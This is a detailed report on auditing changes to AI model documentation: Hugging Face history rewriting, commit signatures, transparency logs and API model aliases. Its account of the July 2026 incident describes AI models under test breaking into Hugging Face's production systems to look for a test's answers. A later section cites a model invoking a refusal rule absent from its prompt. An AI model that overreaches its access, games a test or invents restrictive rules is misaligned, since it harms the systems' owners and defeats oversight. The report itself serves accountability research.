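The same thing happened twice more within two weeks. On September 4 the new links on the GPT-5.5 page included one to a safety overview of Astra, and ConductAtlas described this as "emphasis shifting toward newer model documentation" and the removal of references to earlier security incidents. On September 7 the links on the GPT-5 card changed, and ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed a reference to a security incident, but added that the safety language was unchanged. Someone who read only the first lines of these summaries could have concluded that OpenAI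 was scrubbing its safety documents.

False alarms like these waste time, and after enough of them people stop reading the alerts. A tracker can avoid many of them by discarding menus and link lists before it computes the hash. But a crude filter would also discard text at the bottom of the page, including the footnote where OpenAI explained the ExploitBench score.

Missed changes are a more serious problem. In the August entry, the whole GPT-5.5 page grew from nine sentences to ten. A system card is far longer, so the tracker was evidently monitoring the introductory page and not the card. OpenAI could have rewritten every test result in the card without setting off an alert. The tracker would also have missed the GPT-4.5 deletion, because the deleted sentence was in the fourth section of a PDF, while the landing page has only the introduction and the risk ratings.

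A tracker's alert is best treated as a reason to open the developer's document. For the GPT-5.5 card, opening it takes a minute and shows that OpenAI's dated note of April 24 is the same in both copies. To catch changes in the card itself, a tracker would have to download the full text or PDF at every check and compare it with the previous download.

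## Can a publisher, a host or an intruder alter the record?

The Hugging Face hub keeps old versions of a model card, but a tracker may still be needed to save them because the publisher can delete them and the company controls the servers that hold them. In July 2026 an intruder got into some of the company's systems. An auditor who relies on a version history needs to know what the publisher, Hugging Face and an intruder could each change, and who would notice.

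### What a publisher can remove

Any publisher can use Git's "force-push" command to overwrite a repository's history on the server with a version from their computer. In *Impossible to delete lfs files*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, one user recommends this to free storage space and another reports that it worked. Hugging Face also documents several tools of its own, including a "super-squash" that reduces a whole history to one commit.

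| Action | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a large file | The stored weights | The pointer file, with the hash and size |
| Deleting a pull request's reference | Commits that exist only in that request | The main history |
| Super-squash | All earlier commits and old versions of large files | One commit with the current files |
| Force-push | Any commits the publisher chooses | A new chain with new identifiers |
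| Deleting the repository | Everything | An error message at the old address |

Hugging Face warns publishers that they can't reverse the first three.

A deleted weights file is easy to notice, because the pointer stays in the history and anyone who tries to download that version gets an error. The auditor still has the hash and can use it to recognise the file if somebody else kept a copy. Deleting the weights does not affect the old model cards.

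A super-squash also removes the old cards. If Microsoft squashed the Phi-3 repository today, the warnings and scores from before the June 2024 update would disappear from it. The current card would still cite the previous version's commit, ff07dc01. A reader who found that commit missing would have good reason to suspect a rewrite, but few cards contain such a clue.

Old pull requests can preserve what a squash removes. Each pull request has a reference, which is a name that points to its newest commit. The commits leading up to that one include the main history as it stood at the time. Hugging Face tells publishers that files they have removed from the main history can remain in a pull request's history, even if the pull request never changed them. An auditor who suspects a squash should therefore fetch the pull requests first. A publisher who wants to remove everything must also delete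 these references.

Whole repositories also disappear, taking the weights, card and history with them. Ajibode and colleagues found that 95 of their 52,227 language models (only 0.2%) had become inaccessible by the end of their study, and thought that publishers had probably deleted or renamed the ones they looked into. A publisher can also start a fresh history without squashing the old one, by deleting the repository and uploading the model again under the same name.

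### Reasons for deleting history

Most publishers who delete old versions probably just want to free up storage. A free account includes 100 gigabytes of private storage, enough for 13 copies of Phi-3's weights. Extra public storage costs paying customers up to $12 per terabyte a month, so a publisher who keeps 20 versions of a one-terabyte model might pay $240 a month, which a student would notice but Meta or Microsoft would not.

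Model cards are text and take up almost no space, so storage costs don't explain their loss. A publisher can delete individual weight files and leave the rest of the history alone. The super-squash is quicker, though, and Hugging Face suggests it for very long histories because the website slows down after a few thousand commits. Publishers also have to rewrite history to remove a password or private data, because a new commit that deletes the file leaves the earlier copy in the history.

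In another forum thread, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a user complained that deleting and squashing old checkpoints had not freed the storage. Someone who appeared to be an employee replied that repositories "are meant to version data and keep the history", and that squashing was for reducing the number of commits. They advised the user to save checkpoints in a temporary repository and delete it once the final ones were ready. This is sensible, but it means the final repository's history starts with the finished model.

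### Histories that began later than expected

Researchers have seen a history change without learning why. In *Why do the commit histories of Hugging Face's datasets and models appear recent?*, a forum user reported that the histories of several models and datasets their group had studied in September and October seemed different some months later. The history of gem, a dataset the group had examined in October, now began on January 25.

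Someone replied that people often edit a repository's metadata or improve its card, and that the latest change to gem had fixed a typo. This explains the new commits in a history but not the missing old ones. The researcher asked whether such updates replace the history, and the thread ends without an answer.

Squashing the commits, or deleting and recreating the repository, would produce this result. The title of gem's latest commit, "Update files from the datasets library", suggests that Hugging Face, which maintains that library, may have been copying the files from elsewhere and restarted the history when it changed the process. The thread contains no evidence that anyone was hiding anything.

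The researcher wanted an explanation for a paper because readers would check the histories and find that they didn't match. The post mentions dates but no saved commit identifiers. With one identifier from October, the group could at least have checked whether that commit was still in the history.

### Names and dates

Git takes the author's name from settings on the publisher's computer, so a publisher can enter someone else's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of making a commit as Elon Musk, which a site such as GitHub will link to Musk's profile. The host checks that the person uploading has permission to change the repository, but not that the name on the commit is theirs.

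Dates also come from the publisher's computer, and anybody can set them by hand. Suppose a publisher adds a warning to a card in October and dates the commit to March. If the previous commit is dated September, the false date stands out, because a commit contains the hash of its predecessor and so must be newer. To hide this, the publisher has to insert the warning at the March point in the history and rebuild every later commit with its original date and message. The warning then seems to have been there since March, and only the commit identifiers are different.

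The order of commits is therefore better evidence than their dates. Hugging Face presumably logs when each upload arrives and could use those logs to detect a false date, but outsiders can't see them.

### What a signature proves

Publishers can sign a commit with a private key, a number that only they should have. Others can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature covers the whole commit, including the hashes of its files and of the previous commit, so it shows that someone with the private key approved exactly that content.

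A signature does not show that the date is right or that the model card is true. A publisher who rewrites a history can sign the new commits too. Signing mostly protects readers from impostors, and only in signed commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) points out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository. For example, a company could sign the commit that adds the weights, and an impostor with access to the account could later delete a warning in an unsigned one.

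The hub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature matches a public key in the publisher's account, and "Unverified" if the hub could not confirm the signature. Unsigned commits have no label.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these labels. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a forum user asked where to find publishers' public keys on Hugging Face, since GitHub makes such keys available at a predictable address. Without the keys, Git's checking command could disagree with the hub's label. According to the reply, Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so. Schorlemmer and colleagues also asked the company's engineers for access to the keys, but the engineers declined. The forum user was probably Schorlemmer, whose GitHub key serves as the example in the post, so these may not be independent complaints. A publisher can solve the problem by posting its public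 key on its own website.

GitHub's label for a signed commit can also change when the commit hasn't. Before May 2022, if a person's signing key expired or they revoked it, GitHub showed every commit they had signed as "Unverified". It then changed its rule and showed these commits as "Verified" again, unless someone had compromised the key (GitHub, 2022). Because the label depends on GitHub's policy at the time, an auditor should record the signature itself.

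For now, few publishers on Hugging Face sign their commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined 2.02 million commits from 2023, in about 100,000 models with at least five commits each. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of those commits, and the hub verified 296 signatures, or one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't determine why the other signatures failed. On two other software sites, missing keys, expired keys and other key problems caused more than 99% of failures, so a failed check is weak evidence of forgery.

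Hugging Face could probably get publishers to sign more releases by requiring signatures. Maven Central, which distributes Java software packages, requires them, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 were signed. On Docker Hub, which has built-in signing tools, publishers had signed only 1% of releases, although all the signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that well-known cyberattacks had led publishers to sign more.

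### What the host could change

As the host, Hugging Face can do everything a publisher can. It could also show different visitors different versions of a repository, or falsely label a commit "Verified". The company has little reason to do any of this, since its business depends on people trusting the files it distributes. But an employee with enough access might have a motive, or a government might order a change.

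A host can't change a weights file without changing its SHA-256 hash, and it can't forge a publisher's signature without the private key. But only people who got the original hash or public key beforehand can use it to detect tampering. Someone who gets the file, the hash and the "Verified" label from Hugging Face on the same day is trusting Hugging Face for all three.

### The break-in of July 2026

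In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public service. OpenAI (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased research prototype. The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, and both companies say the models were looking for the answers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and ended on July 13, when the company cut off access.

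The models had enough access to do serious damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach, they also obtained write permissions, which could have let them change files.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the break-in ended. The company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that run on the hub. It made a stronger claim about its software supply chain, the packages and system images it distributes, which it called "verified clean". Its fuller report followed on July 27. According to the passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer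 content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company that suffered the break-in, and they are what Dubach calls "bounded findings". For instance, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit that had shipped through its software supply chain, but the intruder may still have been able to make one. That finding also covers only the company's own software. Neither the first disclosure nor the summary of the later report explains how the company looked for changes to the millions of models that other people publish. It could have compared the stored files with their recorded hashes or with backups, or searched its logs for suspicious activity. Comparing files would be more convincing, because an intruder who controls a machine may be able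 to alter its logs.

iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies after the intrusion. The intruding agents had left behind harmless test code that looked like real tools for hiding an intruder, and responders rebuilt the systems where they couldn't tell the difference. Rebuilding a server is a cautious way to remove malicious software, but it doesn't show whether someone had altered the model files that server could reach.

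Outsiders have examined parts of the incident. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, whom its first disclosure did not name. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on six days at OpenAI's offices to study how the models had behaved and worked together. They did not audit the files on the hub.

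Publishers and users are better placed to check particular models. A publisher can look for commits it didn't make, and Hugging Face advised its users to review recent activity on their accounts. Anyone who downloaded a model before July 11, when the intruder entered the production systems, can compare the hashes of their copy with the current ones.

Hugging Face also revised its report on the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted on July 29 that the company had "quietly updated" it to clarify that Modal, a cloud company, had not itself been hacked. Dubach dates that correction to July 30 and lists it among several dated edits, so Hugging Face may have added the date after Forlini's article. The same edit replaced a firmer statement that the five datasets held answers to the test with one about an apparent connection.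 These changes seem to have made the report more accurate, but anyone relying on its findings about public models should still save a copy, as with any other safety document.

### Checking against an older copy

Someone who first opens a repository after a careful rewrite can't detect the rewrite from the repository alone. Suppose a publisher removes a warning from every past version of a model card and rebuilds the commit history with the original dates. Another publisher who never wrote the warning could have honestly produced the same files and commits, so no test of the contents could tell the two repositories apart. A history with a single commit isn't suspicious either, because most models on the hub have fewer than five commits.

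An auditor who has one old commit identifier can detect the rewrite by copying the repository again and searching all its branches for that identifier. If it is still there, the history up to that commit is unchanged. If it is missing, somebody has rewritten the history or deleted a branch, and the auditor can ask the server for the old commit directly, since Git doesn't always delete replaced commits at once.

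Many people have such an identifier without having planned to keep one, because Hugging Face's download software normally uses it to name a folder on the user's computer. This protects popular models far better than obscure ones. If a share q of downloads leaves somebody with a usable record, the chance that at least one exists after n downloads is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 10,000, Phi-3's 475,938 downloads in a month would leave about 48 such records, and P would be practically 100%. For a model with 50 downloads, P would be 0.5%. The formula assumes that downloads are independent, but many come from the same automated systems, so the real chances are lower.

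An identifier proves that the history changed, but the auditor needs a copy of the old files to see what the publisher removed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) presents a large collection of such copies, called HFTorrent, which holds the histories of 63,182 Hugging Face models, saved over two days in August 2022. The collection takes up about 20 gigabytes, or roughly 0.3 megabytes per model. A single file of BERT's weights takes 440 megabytes, so the collection must hold mostly pointer files and text. An auditor can use it to read old model cards and to identify weights by their hashes, but has to find the weights themselves elsewhere.

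At the same average size, the histories of all two million models now on the hub would take up about 630 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Histories have probably grown since 2022, but even several times that amount would be cheap to store. A university or library could keep a copy and update it daily. Like web archives, the copy would miss any version that a publisher added and erased between updates.

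An auditor who has kept a copy may still have to convince other people that it is genuine. Anyone can build a repository with invented text and old dates, so a publisher accused of deleting a warning could reply that the auditor had made it up. The publisher's signature on the old commit would show that it was genuine, unless someone had stolen the key, but hardly any commits are signed. Without a signature, the auditor needs a second person who independently saved the same commit identifier, or a public record of it from the time, ideally a log that can prove nobody has removed or altered its entries.

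## What would a transparency log add?

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter one without leaving evidence that outsiders can check. Web browsers already depend on such logs, so there is evidence of what the logs catch and what they miss. Programmers have since copied the idea for software, and a few AI developers now sign their models with tools that can use a log.

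### How logs catch false website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and a careless or hacked one can issue a certificate for a website it has no connection to. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a report by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes this attack as the event that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates.

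*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out rules for logging website certificates for the IETF, which publishes internet standards. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which the website can show to browsers. Anyone can read the log, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested. An owner who finds one can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority. The standard does not cover those steps. Laurie and colleagues also note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

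In September 2025, outsiders drew attention to 12 logged certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued them without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were internal tests in which somebody had entered the wrong address. It had already revoked nine, some within minutes, and revoked the other three the day after Cloudflare began investigating. Microsoft, whose software accepted Fina's certificates, moved to block the 12. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

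The logs recorded the certificates, but the first was more than 18 months old before anyone reported the problem. Cloudflare operates a log itself and warns its customers about certificates like these, yet it missed the ones issued for its own address. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and it sent so many irrelevant alerts that the company had not turned them on for all its domains. Staff also misjudged two private reports before a post on a public mailing list got their attention. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not. Those programs would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

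### A tree of eight entries

People could not check a log of millions of entries if they had to download all of it each time. Certificate logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the entries in pairs until only one hash is left. Suppose a log holds eight model cards. With H as the hash function again, the log hashes each card to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), and continues upwards:

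```
                      root
                /              \
           h1234                h5678
          /     \              /     \
       h12       h34        h56       h78
       / \       / \        / \       / \
     h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of entries. If somebody changes a word in the third card, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root.

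To prove that the third card is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. A reader who has the card can do the rest:

1. Hash the card to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two roots match, the card is in the log. This check is called an inclusion proof. To pass it with a forged card, someone would have to find three hashes that lead from that card to the same root, which nobody knows how to do with a function like SHA-256.

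A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. At that size the tree was lopsided, and its root was

root₆ = H(h1234, h56)

With eight entries the root is

root₈ = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two and compares the result with the saved root, then combines all three and compares that result with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted a warning from the third card after the auditor saved the first root, h1234 would be different, and no three hashes could produce both roots.

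An inclusion proof in a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, because each additional hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. With 32-byte hashes, a proof takes 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

Git's chain of commits also reveals changes, but less efficiently. To show that the third commit belongs to a history of a million, someone has to supply every later commit.

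### When a log shows people different histories

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing a regulator the one with a warning in the third card and showing customers the other. Each log has its own root and passes every test above, so neither group notices anything. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that their standard does not prevent it, and they write that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms prevent split views.

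The simplest defence is for people to compare roots. If the regulator and a customer hold different signed roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures together prove that the operator cheated. A split view also has to be maintained. In *Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a log for software written in the programming language Go. They point out that the server must always show the false log to its victim and never to anyone else. If it makes one mistake, the victim's software will find two inconsistent roots.

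Their design also makes victims harder to single out. The server publishes the tree as a set of fixed files called tiles, and everyone requests the same ones, so a request reveals little about who is asking or what they have already seen.

Two kinds of outsider help to keep a log honest. A monitor reads every new entry and looks for anything suspicious. A witness usually ignores what the entries say. It remembers the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof before accepting a new one, and then adds its own signature. Users can refuse any root that too few witnesses have signed. If a root needs signatures from k of n witnesses, an operator with two conflicting roots needs at least

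2k − n

witnesses to sign both. With a rule of three out of five, one dishonest witness can be enough. With four out of five, the operator needs three.

### From software to models

The Go log has run for years and has a stricter purpose than certificate logs. When a programmer adds a particular version of someone else's code, the Go tools look up its hash in the log and compare it with the hash of the download. If the hashes differ, or if the log doesn't return one, the tools stop. This has been the default since Go 1.13. Cox and Valsorda wanted a version number to mean the same code for everyone, and they wrote that even the code's author "should not be able to change the bits" behind it.

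Under that rule, Microsoft could still have retrained Phi-3, but it would have had to give the new weights a new version number. On Hugging Face, by contrast, a normal download follows a branch whose contents are supposed to change. A log could record that the weights behind a name had changed, but the change would be a violation only if the publisher had promised not to change them.

Sigstore, which grew out of the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, combines a log with signatures. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, a publisher first logs in with an ordinary account, such as one from Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The publisher signs the file's hash with that key, sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log called Rekor, and gets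 back an inclusion proof, after which it no longer needs the key.

This avoids many of the problems with expired and missing keys that make older signatures hard to check. The Python Package Index, the main site for Python software, stopped supporting such signatures after few publishers used them and outsiders could not verify many of the existing ones.

In April 2025 Sigstore and its partners, including NVIDIA, released version 1.0 of model-signing, a tool that applies the same process to models. It lists all the files in a model's folder with their hashes and signs the list, so one signature can cover the weights, settings and model card together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format as a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild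 West of ML* recommends that every developer sign its models during training, before anyone uploads them.

Meiklejohn and colleagues, some of whom work on these tools, argue that a logged signature lets users confirm they have the same version of a model as everyone else, and lets publishers notice if somebody signs a model in their name. They also address the objection that such measures take too much computation. On a computer with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, which is 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, of which signing took 0.6 seconds. A hub could probably save some of this time, because Hugging Face already stores a SHA-256 hash for every large file.

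They also consider the objection that the tools are still too immature. In response, they propose starting with the hubs, where one change reaches many publishers, without changing the training software.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, comes closer to covering safety claims. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, claims about how it was made, and claims that it has some property, such as a particular score on a test. A publisher could sign any of these, and could include the model card as a field in the signed statement. If a claim turns out to be false, the user can trust its signer less in future.

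That penalty is mild, and accountability wasn't CoSAI's main concern. CoSAI works on security and explicitly leaves safety, fairness and bias to others. But its format would work just as well for a refusal rate as for a mathematics test score.

### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to check the signatures with a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA, and doesn't mention a public log. The standard allows this, since publishers can use their own keys instead of Sigstore. Users can check the signature to detect whether an intruder has altered a file, but NVIDIA could sign a second version of the same model without leaving a public trace.

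IBM comes closer to what an auditor would want. It began signing all the checkpoints on Hugging Face with the release of the Granite 4.0 family, and IBM's *Granite* describes the newer 4.1 family as signed too. The verification command in IBM's instructions uses Sigstore and checks everything except Git's own folder and the .gitattributes file, so it covers the README, which contains the model card. If somebody changes one word of the model card without signing again, verification fails. IBM still calls the feature experimental, and users have to run the command themselves.

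OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's account name, and records the event in Sigstore's log. This could raise the number of signed models quickly, because publishers don't have to do anything. It also requires trusting the hub to identify uploaders correctly. An intruder with full control of the hub could sign in any publisher's name, but the false signatures would appear in a log that the hub doesn't run, where the publisher could find them.

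Sigstore's announcement names Hugging Face as a site that could build in the tool. Hugging Face's own commit signatures don't use a transparency log.

### An entry for a model, its card and its test results

A log entry for safety claims would have to connect the weights, the card and the test results, because a change in one can make the others misleading. It might look like this:

```
model:           example-7b, version 1.0
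weights:         sha256:41c7...
card:            sha256:9e02...
test results:    sha256:d350...
tested weights:  sha256:41c7...
previous entry:  none
signer:          release@example.com
time:            2026-03-02 14:10 UTC
```

The hash of the test results covers the full record, including the questions, settings and raw answers. The entry also includes a hash of the weights that the developer tested. Reuel and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether their results come from a different version than the one they released, and a reader can check this by comparing the hash of the tested weights with that of the released weights. The timestamp should come from an independent service, as it does in the current version of Rekor, so that readers don't have to trust the publisher's clock.

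Suppose the card in this entry says that the model refuses 96% of dangerous requests in English but only 71% in other languages. In June the publisher deletes the second half of the sentence. The weights stay the same. What an outsider can learn depends on what else the publisher does:

| Publisher's action | Evidence in the log | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logs nothing | No entry matches the current card | The current card |
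| Logs the new card | A new card hash beside the old hashes for weights and test results | The old card, to see which words changed |
| Squashes the repository and denies that the sentence existed | The March entry, with the publisher's signature | A copy of the old card |
| Adds a different warning in October and dates the commit to March | The hash of that card first appears in October | The October card |
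| Persuades the log's operator to delete the March entry | The new root fails the consistency check | A root from before the deletion |

An honest publisher would normally take the second course, and the entry would then be informative even before anyone reads the card. If the card has changed but the model hasn't, the edit might only correct a spelling mistake, but it is worth checking. When new weights appear with old test results, the scores belong to the model the publisher replaced.

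In the third case, the log lets an auditor prove that an old copy of a card is genuine, which Git alone can't do when the commits are unsigned. The auditor hashes the copy and asks for an inclusion proof. If the hash is in the March entry, the publisher's account signed exactly that text in March. To disown the text, the publisher would have to argue that somebody had broken into the account and explain why it hadn't objected at the time.

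### Statements that are logged and false

The publisher in this example could have invented the 96%, and the log would still preserve it. Trail of Bits, a security company that works on Sigstore's monitoring software, warns in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* that an entry isn't trustworthy just because it is in the log. Someone who takes over a publisher's account can log a malicious file too.

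A false entry in a transparency log is more useful to an auditor than a false sentence on a website, because the publisher can't revise it. The entry also identifies the exact weights and test record, so an outsider who reruns the test and gets a different score knows both results are about the same model.

Developers can also mislead people with true entries, for example by logging only the best of several test runs. A developer could make this harder by logging the hash of its test plan before the first run. Reuel and colleagues mention hashes of private plans as one way to support claims about tests that a developer can't publish in full. A developer that logged five plans and revealed one would leave four unexplained entries in the log. But it could still run some informal tests before logging any plan, without outsiders knowing.

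### What never reaches the log

Certificate logs are nearly complete because browsers enforce logging. Many browsers refuse a certificate unless at least two logs have accepted it, so a website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors. The Go tools create a similar incentive. Model downloads have no comparable check, so a publisher faces no penalty for skipping the log.

Hugging Face could change this by having its download software warn users when a model or model card has no matching log entry. Refusing the download would be more effective, but it would block most of the hub's two million models on the first day. Requiring entries only for the few hundred most popular models seems more realistic, since they account for most downloads.

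Even a complete log may not store the documents. Certificate logs store whole certificates, but Rekor keeps only the hash, the signature and details of the signer. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to store the signed statements next to the files they describe. If the publisher later deletes its March card and nobody else has a copy, the log proves that a different card existed but not what it contained. A monitor that relied on Rekor alone would see that release@example.com had signed something, but would need the statement from the publisher to find out that only the card had changed.

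A log made for model cards could also store their text. The 2023 counts from Hugging Face suggest a rate of 0.6 card edits per model. At that rate, two million models would produce 1.2 million card versions, which would take up 12 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. But nobody can remove anything from such a log, including a home address pasted into a card by mistake. A reasonable compromise is to log only hashes and have several libraries keep the texts. The libraries could then delete private data when they must, and the log would still show that a text once existed.

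Rekor also starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, which keeps operating costs low. Sigstore advises publishers to save the inclusion proof they receive when they sign. Anyone who may need to prove in 2030 what a card said in 2026 should save it too.

### Who would watch

Trail of Bits writes that a log loses much of its value if nobody monitors the new entries. Rekor already has some monitoring. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* reports that Purdue University checks that the log only grows, and Trail of Bits has been preparing a free program, rekor-monitor, that can also alert people when somebody signs with their identity. Sigstore still described witnesses as coming soon when it released Rekor v2, but NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists them among the log's features.

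Most of this protects publishers from impostors. A bank has good reason to look for false certificates in its name, and a software developer wants to know if someone else has released a program under its account. But a publisher that quietly weakens its own model card already knows about the change and has no reason to report it. Customers, competitors, researchers and regulators need to watch instead, and for any one of them, reading thousands of harmless edits may take more effort than it is worth. Cloudflare found the volume of entries unmanageable even when it was protecting its own name.

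A software monitor could do some of the sorting by ignoring entries for obscure models and comparing the old and new cards only where the weights are unchanged. A person would still have to decide whether a deleted sentence was a safety claim. For the 500 most popular models, this might be part-time work for one person if cards change as rarely as the commit studies suggest.

### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

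Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by a third party, rather than the weights the developer signed. Quantizing stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. None of the 198 repositories that qualified published enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

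The result is less bad than it sounds, because the file format has no place to record how the conversion software was built, so every repository was bound to fail that part of the check. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The model cards alone were not enough to recreate the standard 4-bit files. After the researchers worked out two missing settings, one of which affects how the computer rounds numbers, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five did on another.

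The third party could sign its copy and log the signature, but this would prove only who had made the copy. To connect the copy with the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. If the converter recorded its settings, a log entry could include them with the hashes of the original weights and the copy, so that anyone could check the link. A customer who uses a model through an API can't check this, because the company never provides a file to hash.

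## Can the same be done for models served only through an API?

Outsiders can't get the files of a model served only through an API or see the software around it. Before a request reaches the weights, that software may add a system prompt, filter the text or send the request to a different model. A change to any of these steps can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

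Filters can matter just as much. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two have the same weights, so a hash of the weights would be identical for both, but Fable has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task.

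The system card for the two models also reports that some answers to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai. Companies that use the API write their own system prompts, so they may not have received the fix.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, always refers to the same version of a served model. An alias, such as gpt-5, can later refer to a different version. Aliases let customers get improvements without editing their software, but a test result for an alias applies only to the version it referred to on the day of the test.

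The Chinese company DeepSeek used the alias deepseek-chat for more than two years. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name referred to ten versions between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed it to an eleventh, V4-Flash. Some updates were large. The one on March 24, 2025, raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4, and customers who had tested deepseek-chat the day before had results for a different model.

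DeepSeek announced each of these changes with a date and a version, so customers who read the log could learn of them. The entries mostly give scores for programming, mathematics and similar abilities, and none shows how often the new version refuses dangerous requests.

DeepSeek planned to retire the alias deepseek-chat on July 24, 2026. One of the replacement names, deepseek-v4-flash, was also an alias, despite its version number. A week after the planned retirement date, DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it. In September the company retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. A version number in a name therefore doesn't guarantee that the name refers to a fixed snapshot. Customers need the provider's written promise that the version won't change.

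Even a matching version name may not be enough. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two routes to Google's Gemini that returned the same version name but behaved differently. In about one refusal in ten, the model on one route cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in its system prompt, but it never did so on the other route. The customer cannot tell whether the model invented the rule or software between the customer and the model added it.

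### What providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall used 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety evaluations and related matters to score nine developers that sell access to their own models. They used four separate questions to score seven hosts, companies that serve models from several developers. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

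The developers averaged 16.4 of 37 points. OpenAI had the most with 23, and Meta the fewest with 8. These are some of the results:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety test scores | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot identifier that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| A full list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
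| Change notes that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link a response to the evaluation of the version served | 0 of 9 |

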